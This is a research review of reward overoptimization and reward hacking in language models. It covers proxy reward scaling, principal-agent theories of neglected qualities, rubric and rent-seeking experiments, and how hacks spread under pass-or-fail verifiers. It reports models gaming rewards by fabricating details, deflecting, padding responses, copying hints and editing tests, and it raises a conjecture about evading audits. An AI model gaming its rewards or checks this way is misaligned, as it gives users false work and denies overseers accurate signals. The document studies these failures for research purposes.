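Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to increase the number. They evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

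They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak scores of ten proxies for four choices of f. The R² values in several settings were:

| Proxy and labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M | √(log M) and log M separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 | No |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 | No |
| 1.7B, noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 | No |
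| 4B, noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 | Yes |

Tilting gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The results clearly favour slow, logarithmic growth over growth with M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, statistical tests could not separate the two under either method, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M) for both larger proxies. The two are hard to distinguish partly because √(log M) grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For ten proxies spaced evenly on that scale, a straight line in log M reproduces about 99.8% of the variation in √(log M).

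The comparison is also complicated because the proxies differed in training length as well as dataset size. Each update of the reward model used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues had checked the effect of extra passes in their own setting, where four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss almost unchanged, at 0.684 compared with 0.686 after one pass. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. A similar control would help here.

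The other complication is the limit of 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats. If the gold score were still rising at that point for the largest datasets, the measured peaks would be too low, and that alone would flatten the curve.

A larger problem is that the experiment does not meet the theory's assumptions. The test prompts were not in the training data, so their responses were almost all new to the reward model. In the theory, comparisons give no information about new responses, so the gain on them should be zero. The actual gains must come from the reward model generalising, which the independence assumption leaves out. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts, but they do not measure it. The gold scores were also not normally distributed on the four prompts they examined, and all four had a longer tail of low scores. The experiment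 supports the formula as a description but does little to confirm the explanation behind it.

### Does the theory predict a fall or only a ceiling?

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget at about log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. Their theorem shows that a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling, but not that it does harm. The bound is consistent with a gold score that either levels off or collapses after rising.

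The ideal proxy in their proof gives each response its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so any policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so maximising the proxy within the larger budget cannot lower either average. The ideal proxy also removes the winner's curse, because it has already lowered its estimates for responses with little evidence.

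Unlike an ideal estimator, a real reward model may give high scores to responses that its training data barely covers. Gold reward can then fall, but the size of the fall depends on the reward model's errors, which the theory does not describe. Aouad and colleagues also fit only the highest gold score for each proxy, so their test leaves out what happens after the peak. Their law therefore complements Gao and colleagues' formulas, which describe the fall but do not explain how it depends on the amount of data.

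Best-of-n data could test a further prediction of the theory. KL is about log n − 1, so a useful KL budget between log(p√(2M)) and log(2pM) implies that the n at which the gold score stops improving should grow at a rate between √M and M. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons should therefore multiply that n by roughly 22 to 500. If that n hardly changed while the height of the peak kept following √(log M), this would be evidence against the proposed explanation, even though the fit was good.

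These experiments did not train a policy, since both best-of-n and tilting choose from responses that the starting model had already written. Reinforcement learning can move towards responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples, and the reward model's errors may be quite different on those responses. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. A test with policy training would have to track the gold score well past its peak, because some training runs from 2026 levelled off instead of falling, and a plateau and a decline can look much the same until training has continued for some time.

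## Testing where a trained model cuts effort

Gold reward can level off because a model has stopped changing, or because it keeps improving in some respects while getting worse in others. The average score looks the same in both cases. Economists have studied a similar problem in which an employer pays for the parts of a job that are easy to measure and the worker neglects the rest. Applied to language models, their theory predicts which qualities of a response will suffer, so testing it requires measuring each quality separately.

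### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Critics argued that teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, and that a fixed salary would work better.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost for it. The employer sees noisy measures of performance and pays a fixed salary plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer has an accurate measure of task 1 but no measure of task 2. The best rate is then

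rate = B₁ − s · B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on each task, and s is the effort that the worker takes away from task 2 for each extra unit on task 1. If both values are 1 and an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best rate is 0.5. If it instead leads to an extra half-hour of other teaching, because students who know the basics are easier to teach, s is −0.5 and the best rate is 1.5. Noise in the measure lowers the rate in both cases, because a cautious worker wants compensation for the risk.

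In their more extreme example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and for a fixed fee will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus. This result holds only if effort on the two tasks is perfectly interchangeable.

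The parallel with language models is loose, because a model has no wage and no dislike of work. The scarce resource might be response length, reasoning tokens or the capacity of the network. The theory's distinction between qualities that compete and qualities that help each other is more useful. Completeness competes with conciseness almost by definition, whereas rewarding careful reasoning could improve accuracy even if nobody measures accuracy. The theory therefore doesn't predict that every unrewarded quality will decline, and a researcher has to find out which qualities compete before testing it.

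### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a harsher conclusion. It models a world where people care about several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a system keeps changing that world to increase a proxy that depends on only some of them. If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the system could still trade a little of it for more proxy reward.

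Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, the total is 16. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four equal 5. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement each reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

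The loss in this example is limited because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, each further increase in an attribute must add less utility or use more resources than the last, and an attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. For example, suppose two attributes a and b can add up to at most zero, and utility is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ. If the proxy is a, utility falls from −2 when both are zero to about −148 when a reaches 5 and b falls to −5, and it keeps falling as a increases.

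The two models differ over how far an unrewarded quality can fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor may stop sweeping up, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system would damage the furniture if that made the work go faster. In the multitask model, an unrewarded quality stops declining once it gets no effort, and it can improve if it benefits from effort on a rewarded one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, once resources run short, further proxy gains have to come from the omitted attributes until these reach their minimum. It would be evidence against their model if a trained model kept gaining proxy reward long after resources ran short while the omitted qualities stayed level. If those qualities fell far below their level in the starting model, that would be hard to explain with the multitask model.

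Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies are to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes or to update the proxy often. They prove that updating the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource guarantees an improvement, provided the system wastes nothing and the next update comes soon enough.

### An index for each quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI. They assume that a response has several qualities, that evaluation covers only some of them, that training responds to evaluation, and that the model has a limited amount of effort to spend. A fifth assumption, about tools, comes in later. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns, and the model behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. The weights are

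λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality

(1 − λ)w for an unmeasured quality

Here w is how much the designers value the quality and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the designers' aims that the model has absorbed. Dividing each weight by w gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index:

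D = λr/w + (1 − λ) for a measured quality

D = 1 − λ for an unmeasured quality

Suppose accuracy and clarity are valued equally, with w = 1 for both, but the evaluation measures only accuracy, with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The index is then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the best allocation gives each quality effort in proportion to the square of its index, a ratio of 1 to 0.25. The model therefore puts 80% of its effort into accuracy and 20% into clarity. Compared with an even split, accuracy is 26% higher, clarity is 37% lower, and their sum is 5% lower.

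Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities get less effort than they ideally should. They also claim that a higher index means more effort, but this holds only for qualities of equal value. If the designers valued clarity four times as much as accuracy, clarity would still have the lower index, but its weight would be 2 to accuracy's 1, and it would get 80% of the effort instead of the ideal 94%. With square-root returns, the index ranks qualities by how their effort compares with the ideal, not by the effort itself.

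Only the ratios between indices affect how effort is split, so a measured quality with an index below 1 does not always get too little effort. If r for accuracy drops to 0.9 in the original example, accuracy has an index of 0.95 but still gets about 78% of the effort, when the ideal is 50%.

Because the theory defines neglect relative to an ideal allocation, an unmeasured quality can improve during training and still count as neglected. A single run is therefore unlikely to refute the theory. One alternative is to train two copies of a model with the same budget, rewarding accuracy in one run and clarity in the other. If the theory is right, each quality should end up lower in the run that doesn't reward it.

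### More tools and more capable models

Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that tools multiply the number of qualities. With T tools there are at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact. Each interacting pair adds a quality of its own, such as whether the agent passes the output of one tool correctly to the other. If α is 0.5 and developers evaluate one quality per tool, they cover 4 out of 7 qualities with 4 tools and 20 out of 115 with 20 tools. Coverage approaches zero as T grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as T². Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound.

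The fall in coverage follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion about severity needs a further assumption about the reward weights. Suppose all qualities have equal value, with square-root returns, λ = 0.5 and r = w for each measured quality. True quality is then 4.6% below its best possible level with 4 tools and 4.8% below with 20. With 200 tools the shortfall is 0.9%, because nearly all the qualities are unmeasured and get equal effort. If the reward weights instead always add up to the total value of all the qualities, each measured quality gets more weight as coverage falls, and the shortfall grows from 8% with 4 tools to 32% with 20. A test would therefore have to track the reward weights as well as the number of tools.

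Wang and Huang also conjecture that a model only shifts effort between qualities until it reaches some capability threshold, above which it also spends effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate. A more capable model might then produce worse results. The argument assumes that evaluation coverage never grows as models become more capable, and Wang and Huang have not verified in general that the balance between honest work and manipulation shifts at only one capability level.

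### Counting qualities and estimating λ

Testing the index requires deciding what counts as a measured quality, and Wang and Huang are inconsistent about this. In response to the objection that a single reward model could judge everything, they count a single score as one measured quality, however complex the model behind it. But when they explain sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, they treat one reward model as giving separate weights to accuracy and user satisfaction. They also propose calculating each weight from how the score changes with that quality.

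A single score can reward many qualities. If a reward model's score is 0.7 times accuracy plus 0.3 times clarity, the trained model can raise its score by improving either. If users value the two in the same proportion, maximising the score leads to the ideal split of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework allows one aggregate measure to reflect many activities. For reward models, the weights therefore seem more important than the number of scores.

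Weights can also be negative, which Wang and Huang's assumptions exclude. For example, a reward model that prefers long responses gives conciseness a negative weight. If r is −0.5 for conciseness, with w = 1 and λ = 0.5, the index is 0.25, lower than the 0.5 of an unmeasured quality. The prediction that unmeasured qualities suffer most is then wrong, and a researcher who checked only those qualities would miss the worst problem.

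Estimating λ is harder. In the two-quality example, the 80/20 split determines only that λr/(1 − λ) equals 1, which holds for λ = 0.5 and r = 1, λ = 0.2 and r = 4, or λ = 0.8 and r = 0.25. If researchers choose λ and r after seeing the result, they can fit any split that favours the measured quality. They need to measure r on the reward model and estimate λ from other data, then predict the split.

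Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This may not work for a trained model, because habits it learned during training can persist when nobody is scoring it. The behaviour would then differ little, and λ would look small even if evaluation had shaped most of it. Another check is possible when several qualities are unmeasured. They all share the index 1 − λ, so under equal square-root returns the agent's effort on each should fall short of the ideal by the same proportion.

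*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a distortion index based on Wang and Huang's work, but results from it would not test their formula. The library's index is 1 minus the ratio of the evaluation's coverage of a quality to its coverage of the best-covered quality. This index leaves out r, w and λ, and it is high for a neglected quality, whereas Wang and Huang's is low.

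### Rubrics with visible weights

The weights are easier to see when developers train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a stated weight for each. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics for chat, science and medicine. In chat, the total rubric score kept rising while conciseness scores fell steadily, even though the rubrics rewarded conciseness. The model met more criteria by listing redundant or irrelevant content. Qualities that improved generally carried much more weight than those that stagnated or declined.

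Xia and colleagues then grouped the criteria into broad dimensions, put the dimension scores on the same scale, and weighted them equally. Conciseness held up better. Over the last third of training, the average score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, was 72.5, compared with 67.4 for ordinary rubric training. The total rubric score grew about as fast under both methods. In medicine, where the weights were more balanced to begin with, the method did about as well as randomly dropping criteria during training. The experiment is good evidence that reward weights affect which qualities a model neglects, because changing the weights moved the outcome in the predicted direction. But rescaling the scores also changes the training signal in other ways, so the weights may not explain the whole effect.

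Conciseness also shows a limit of Wang and Huang's model, which assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Text added to satisfy another criterion makes a response less concise, however much effort goes into concision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the qualities share a constraint, describes this better.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on qualities that a rubric omits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific rubrics. Even when they used an accurate judge in training, strong models that graded with the rubrics preferred the trained model, while strong models that graded without them preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that ask whether something is present. Factual correctness, conciseness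 and relevance fell below their starting levels, the kind of decline that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. The link between the rubrics' structure and the decline is only a correlation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also separate omissions in the rubric from errors by the judge. They took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. Such a response exploits the judge's faulty measurement of something the rubric covers, so it is not evidence that models neglect unmeasured qualities.

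One of their measurements resembles the comparison that Wang and Huang propose for λ. They sampled responses from a model that had the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely the same responses were without the rubric. Over each training run, changes in this gap correlated with the reward from the stronger judges at 0.91 to 0.97. But the gap measures how far a model has absorbed the rubric, and 1 − λ refers to the designers' actual aims, including those the rubric leaves out.

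### How much of the proxy gain is real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow a different idea from economics, that a firm seeks rent when it profits from a regulator's decisions without producing anything of equal value. They treat the language model as the firm and the proxy reward model as the regulator, and use "rent" to mean proxy reward that gold reward does not support. They cite Wang and Huang's model as a theoretical counterpart but do not estimate its index.

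Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on small Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They tested all four combinations of language model and proxy, with three seeds for each. The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. All the proxies learned from comparisons in the same pool, labelled using the gold reward. Because Qwen learned faster, the researchers gave its proxy fewer comparisons, so that both proxies picked the better response 79.8% of the time. The proxies therefore differed mainly in the kinds of mistake they made. Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and main analyses before each experiment and logged later changes, which makes the results more credible as tests.

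They summarise each run with a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting models' scores. If proxy reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the proxy gain has no matching gain in gold reward. An index above 1 means that gold reward fell. The table gives the index at the end of training, along with results from two sets of questions, one of ordinary factual questions and one about made-up studies, laws, novels and other things.

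| Language model | Proxy | Capture index | Correct answers | No answer | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was therefore not matched by a gain in gold reward. Some of this would occur even without learned exploitation. The proxies' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold reward, so if their errors were simple normal noise, gold reward would rise by about 0.7 for each unit of proxy reward, and the capture index would be about 0.3. Best-of-n sampling gave values close to this, from 0.24 to 0.37 at 4 nats. The final values under reinforcement learning were higher. In one run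 that used Qwen for both roles, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, whereas simple noise would keep it constant.

The index also differed more between the two language models than between the two proxies, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the weaker Llama starting model having less real quality to gain. Better proxies lowered the index. In best-of-64 sampling, raising the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 80,000 cut the average from 0.42 to 0.17. Using a proxy from the same family as the language model made almost no difference to the index, although such proxies scored their own family's responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher.

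Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In the run with rising capture, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Across the runs, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, partly because gold reward fell by 0.067 in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. This is weak evidence, because that fall is within the range of the main runs. The penalty is a plausible explanation, but testing it properly would require several seeds at each penalty strength.

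### What each reward model paid for

The two proxies were equally accurate but produced nearly opposite behaviour. Models trained against the Qwen proxy answered almost everything and invented details about nearly every nonexistent item. Models trained against the Llama proxy mostly deflected factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. In both cases, the proxy received what looked like a good response, with either confident details or apparent diligence.

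Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn whatever the reward model rewards. To measure how strongly a behaviour was rewarded, they compared proxy scores for responses with and without it. The Qwen proxy scored invented details above honest uncertainty by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the starting models' responses. This fits what the models learned, but both starting models already invented details most of the time, so there was little room for an increase.

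The Llama proxy fits less neatly. It initially gave no extra reward for invented details in the Qwen model's responses, but it seems to have given about 0.56 standard deviations more for them in the Llama model's. Training still cut the Llama model's fabrication from 95% to 30%. One possible explanation is that the proxy rewarded deflection, which is different from admitting uncertainty, even more than fabrication. However, its preference for deflection appeared in measurements made after training on the Qwen model, so this explanation was not predicted in advance. A stronger test would measure the reward for every likely alternative before training and then predict which one the model will come to favor.

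Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed with training. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking factual questions in several forms, including one in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and checking how far the models shifted towards that answer. The proxies gave similar scores whether or not a response followed the suggestion, while gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that did. Sycophantic responses therefore had a rent premium of 0.37 to 1.37, meaning that the proxies overrated them by that much more than other responses. Agreeing earned no extra proxy reward, so this large gap between proxy and gold reward did not lead to more sycophancy. Predictions of what a model will learn should therefore consider differences in proxy reward, not only where the proxy is most wrong.

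To find out which visible habits contributed to the rent, they removed one habit at a time and rescored the responses. Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when Qwen served as both language model and proxy, but for at most 4% with the Llama proxy, where lists of external resources accounted for about 5%. Length and all the removable habits together explained at most about half of the rent. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became more common during preference training, then stayed level when the developers switched to verifiable rewards.

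Wang and colleagues also tested audits, in which training replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward for some responses and adds a penalty for large amounts of rent. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better, as measured by separate judge models, than rare audits with large penalties and the same expected penalty. This differs from the classic economic theory of punishment, in which only the expected penalty matters. The difference may be partly because a rare, very large penalty lets a few responses dominate an update.

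### Which predictions these data reach

The results from the two proxies support the most basic multitask prediction, that behaviour follows the reward's weights. The test is fairly clean because the proxies had the same accuracy and learned from the same pool of comparisons. The results do not test the ranking from Wang and Huang's index, because nobody estimated λ or how much designers value each quality. Xia and colleagues came closer by changing the weights, but they did not calculate the index either.

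The evidence is mixed on whether models neglect what the reward cannot detect. Neither proxy could recognise correct answers, and the share of correct answers fell in all four combinations of proxy and model. Under the Qwen proxy, accuracy on the questions the models answered fell from about 46% to 39% for Qwen and from 44% to 33% for Llama. Llama's accuracy may have fallen partly because it attempted more questions. Under the Llama proxy, the share of correct answers fell mainly because the models stopped answering. When Qwen did answer, it was right about 64% of the time, more often than before training. The proxies also failed to reward resistance to a user's wrong suggestion, but this resistance hardly changed.

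The levelling-off fits the limited shortfall in Wang and Huang's model better than the unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but it is not enough to decide between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system pursues the proxy without restraint, while these runs had a KL penalty and stopped after 600 steps. The average gold score could also have levelled off while an omitted quality was still declining.

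The assumption of a fixed budget also looks doubtful. In the rent-seeking experiments, average response length grew from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847, so the models were producing more tokens as well as reallocating effort. Holding length constant would make the test cleaner, although reward models may reward length itself.

None of these experiments varied the number of tools. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same base model different sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. The task would have to stay the same, because an agent with more tools often gets harder work. A gap in hidden tests that grew with the size of a coding task would be only indirect evidence about tools.

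The capability threshold is also untested. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that exploitation grew by nearly the same amount as with 7 billion, but they measured how often models benefited from the judge's errors, not whether models made their outputs harder to judge. Wang and colleagues audited only responses on which two proxies disagreed by more than a set amount. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below that cutoff, which hints at evasion, but the difference from runs with random audits was not statistically clear. Even a clear difference would show that the model avoided audits, not that it made its work harder to evaluate.

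## Testing how hacking spreads under pass-or-fail rewards

A verifier gives every response it accepts the same reward, so an accepted hack earns no more than an accepted correct solution. Hacks can still replace correct solutions, because a language model's responses all depend on the same parameters and an update can raise the probability of some more than others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes this process mathematically for a verifier whose flaws stay fixed during training.

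They sort responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones. A hack is any wrong response that the verifier accepts, even if it passes by luck. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. They describe the language model at any point in training by its acceptance p, the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and by q, the share of accepted responses that are hacks. A fraction p(1 − q) of all responses are correct, and a fraction pq are hacks. The average reward is p, whatever the value of q.

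### When reward rises and correctness falls

Suppose p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Correct answers fall from 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% to 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of all responses, and hacks rise from 6% to 21%. A developer who watched only the reward would see a gain of ten percentage points. Correctness would have held steady if q had risen only to 0.23.

In general, correctness changes at the rate

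(1 − q)p′ − pq′

where p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change. The quantity (1 − q)p′ is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses, and pq′ is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks. Correctness falls when

pq′ > (1 − q)p′

Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises and correctness falls between some two points in a run if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. Two such points form the kind of pair that makes a proxy hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the pair exists, not that a run visits both members.

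The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps, so the reward never falls. The inequality itself follows from writing correctness as p(1 − q), so no measurement could contradict it. The testable part of the theory is its explanation of why q changes.

### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues track the log odds z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rise whenever q rises. Let s_C, s_H and s_R be the gradients of the log probabilities of three groups of responses: correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises its group's probability fastest.

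The gradient of the reward is p[(1 − q)s_C + q·s_H], so each accepted group pulls on the parameters in proportion to its probability. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, the same gradient also equals p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_C + q·s_H − s_R]. The log odds change at a rate equal to the dot product of this gradient with s_H − s_C, which gives

z′ = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q‖s_H − s_C‖²]

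The hacked share grows when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Hack bias is q‖s_H − s_C‖², where q is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. Hacks contribute that same fraction of the parameter update. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions s_H and s_C stay the same, so the hacked share can grow faster as it gets larger.

The other quantity, correctness-to-hack leakage, is (s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_R). It measures whether learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Suppose most rejected responses run out of tokens before they finish, and hacks are very short. Learning to be brief makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and hacks more likely still, so leakage is positive. If hacks instead come from the same confused reasoning as rejected responses, learning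 to avoid that reasoning also reduces hacks, and leakage is negative.

Negative leakage creates a tipping point. Hacks gain on correct responses only if

q > −leakage / ‖s_H − s_C‖²

Moya and colleagues analyze the simplest case, a single prompt with one response in each group and a separate parameter for each response. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the tipping point is 50%. Whichever accepted response is already more common gains on the other, so a rare hack never takes over. The noise model of reward error instead predicts that the hacked share stays constant on each prompt.

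A large language model shares parameters across responses in far more complicated ways, so its leakage could be positive or negative. When q is close to zero, hack bias is usually negligible. If the theory is right, a hack that starts out rare can spread only if leakage is positive.

An apparently sudden takeover by hacks on a training curve is weak evidence of a threshold, because the equation produces the same shape when the log odds, z, rise at a constant rate. Suppose z rises by 0.05 per step and the hacked share starts at 0.1%. The share takes 94 steps to reach 10% and another 88 to reach 90%, so an ordinary plot looks flat for a long time before hacks take over. Starting at 0.01% would delay the whole curve by 46 steps.

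### Why the training record cannot reveal hacks

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot find the hacks by studying the training record alone, even though it includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the language model's parameters and gradients.

The argument compares two possible worlds with the same verifier. In the first, every accepted response is correct, and in the second, some accepted responses are wrong. The training runs in both worlds start from the same language model and use the same random numbers, so at every step they sample the same response, receive the same verdict and make the same update. Their records are therefore identical. Any detector that uses only the record gives the same result in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the hacks in the second.

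Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks isn't enough to predict which ones. If all the "correct" and "hacked" labels on accepted responses were swapped, the record would stay the same, but any prediction about a given response that was right before would now be wrong. No update is guaranteed to reduce hacking either, because one that reduces hacks under the first labelling reduces correct responses under the second.

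KL penalties have this problem too, because they limit how far the hack rate can move but not whether it rises or falls. If the trained model is K nats from the starting model, their probabilities of hacking differ by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most ten percentage points, while 2 nats allows any change.

The proof covers every possible labelling, including absurd ones in which a program that rewrites its own tests counts as correct. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows what the task requires can rule these out. A human reviewer or a language-model judge can therefore still detect hacks, but only by using knowledge of the task that the verifier lacks.

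### Tests in small settings

The theory's most direct tests are simulations with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where Moya and colleagues could calculate every probability and gradient exactly. In one set, acceptance started at two thirds, leakage started at −1 and the squared distance at 4, which puts the tipping point at a hacked share of 25%. They then varied the starting share:

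| Starting hacked share | Bias plus leakage at the start | Correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

The results fit the predicted tipping point. Another comparison kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness began to fall early with leakage of +1 but kept rising with leakage of −3. The features of responses that earn no reward can therefore determine whether hacks spread. These results held on average over ten random draws of the features. The simulations confirm that the equations describe gradient flow, as they must, and small discrete steps gave nearly the same curves.

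Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so copying the hint was a hack. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

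From one starting mixture, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. From the other, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Correctness fell with all five random seeds from both mixtures.

This confirms that reward and correctness can diverge under a realistic training algorithm, but it barely tests the theory of growth. The hacked share started at 56% and 61%, already a majority, and the fine-tuning had taught the model how to hack. Moya and colleagues report bias and leakage only for the simulations. A stronger test would estimate both in the language model, start some runs below the predicted tipping point, and check whether the hacked share falls.

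They also tested a remedy that uses outside audits to reveal whether accepted responses are really correct. The method estimates which direction in parameter space makes hacks more likely, removes the part that would change acceptance, and moves the parameters the opposite way. From the first starting mixture, auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them, about 72 per run, raised it to 95.2%. A simpler version without the removal step finished slightly higher, at 98.4% and 96.1%, but improved more slowly at first.

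### Hacks learned with and without demonstrations

In the Countdown-Code experiments, hacks began in the minority. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned language models on the task, which lets a model edit both its solution and the test. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic despite the loophole.

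They then took the models that had resisted and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the tests, a common way to filter synthetic data, and this left some hacks in the training set. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions were hacks, or roughly 190.

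Hack rates were still near zero after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning they peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Some models began hacking after their true performance had stopped improving. Others stopped producing correct solutions they had been able to find, which is the case described by the inequality for falling correctness.

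To test the effect of the amount of contamination separately, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began later with 5% contamination than with 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hack rate eventually reached about 80% at all three levels. With 5% contamination, it levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher levels.

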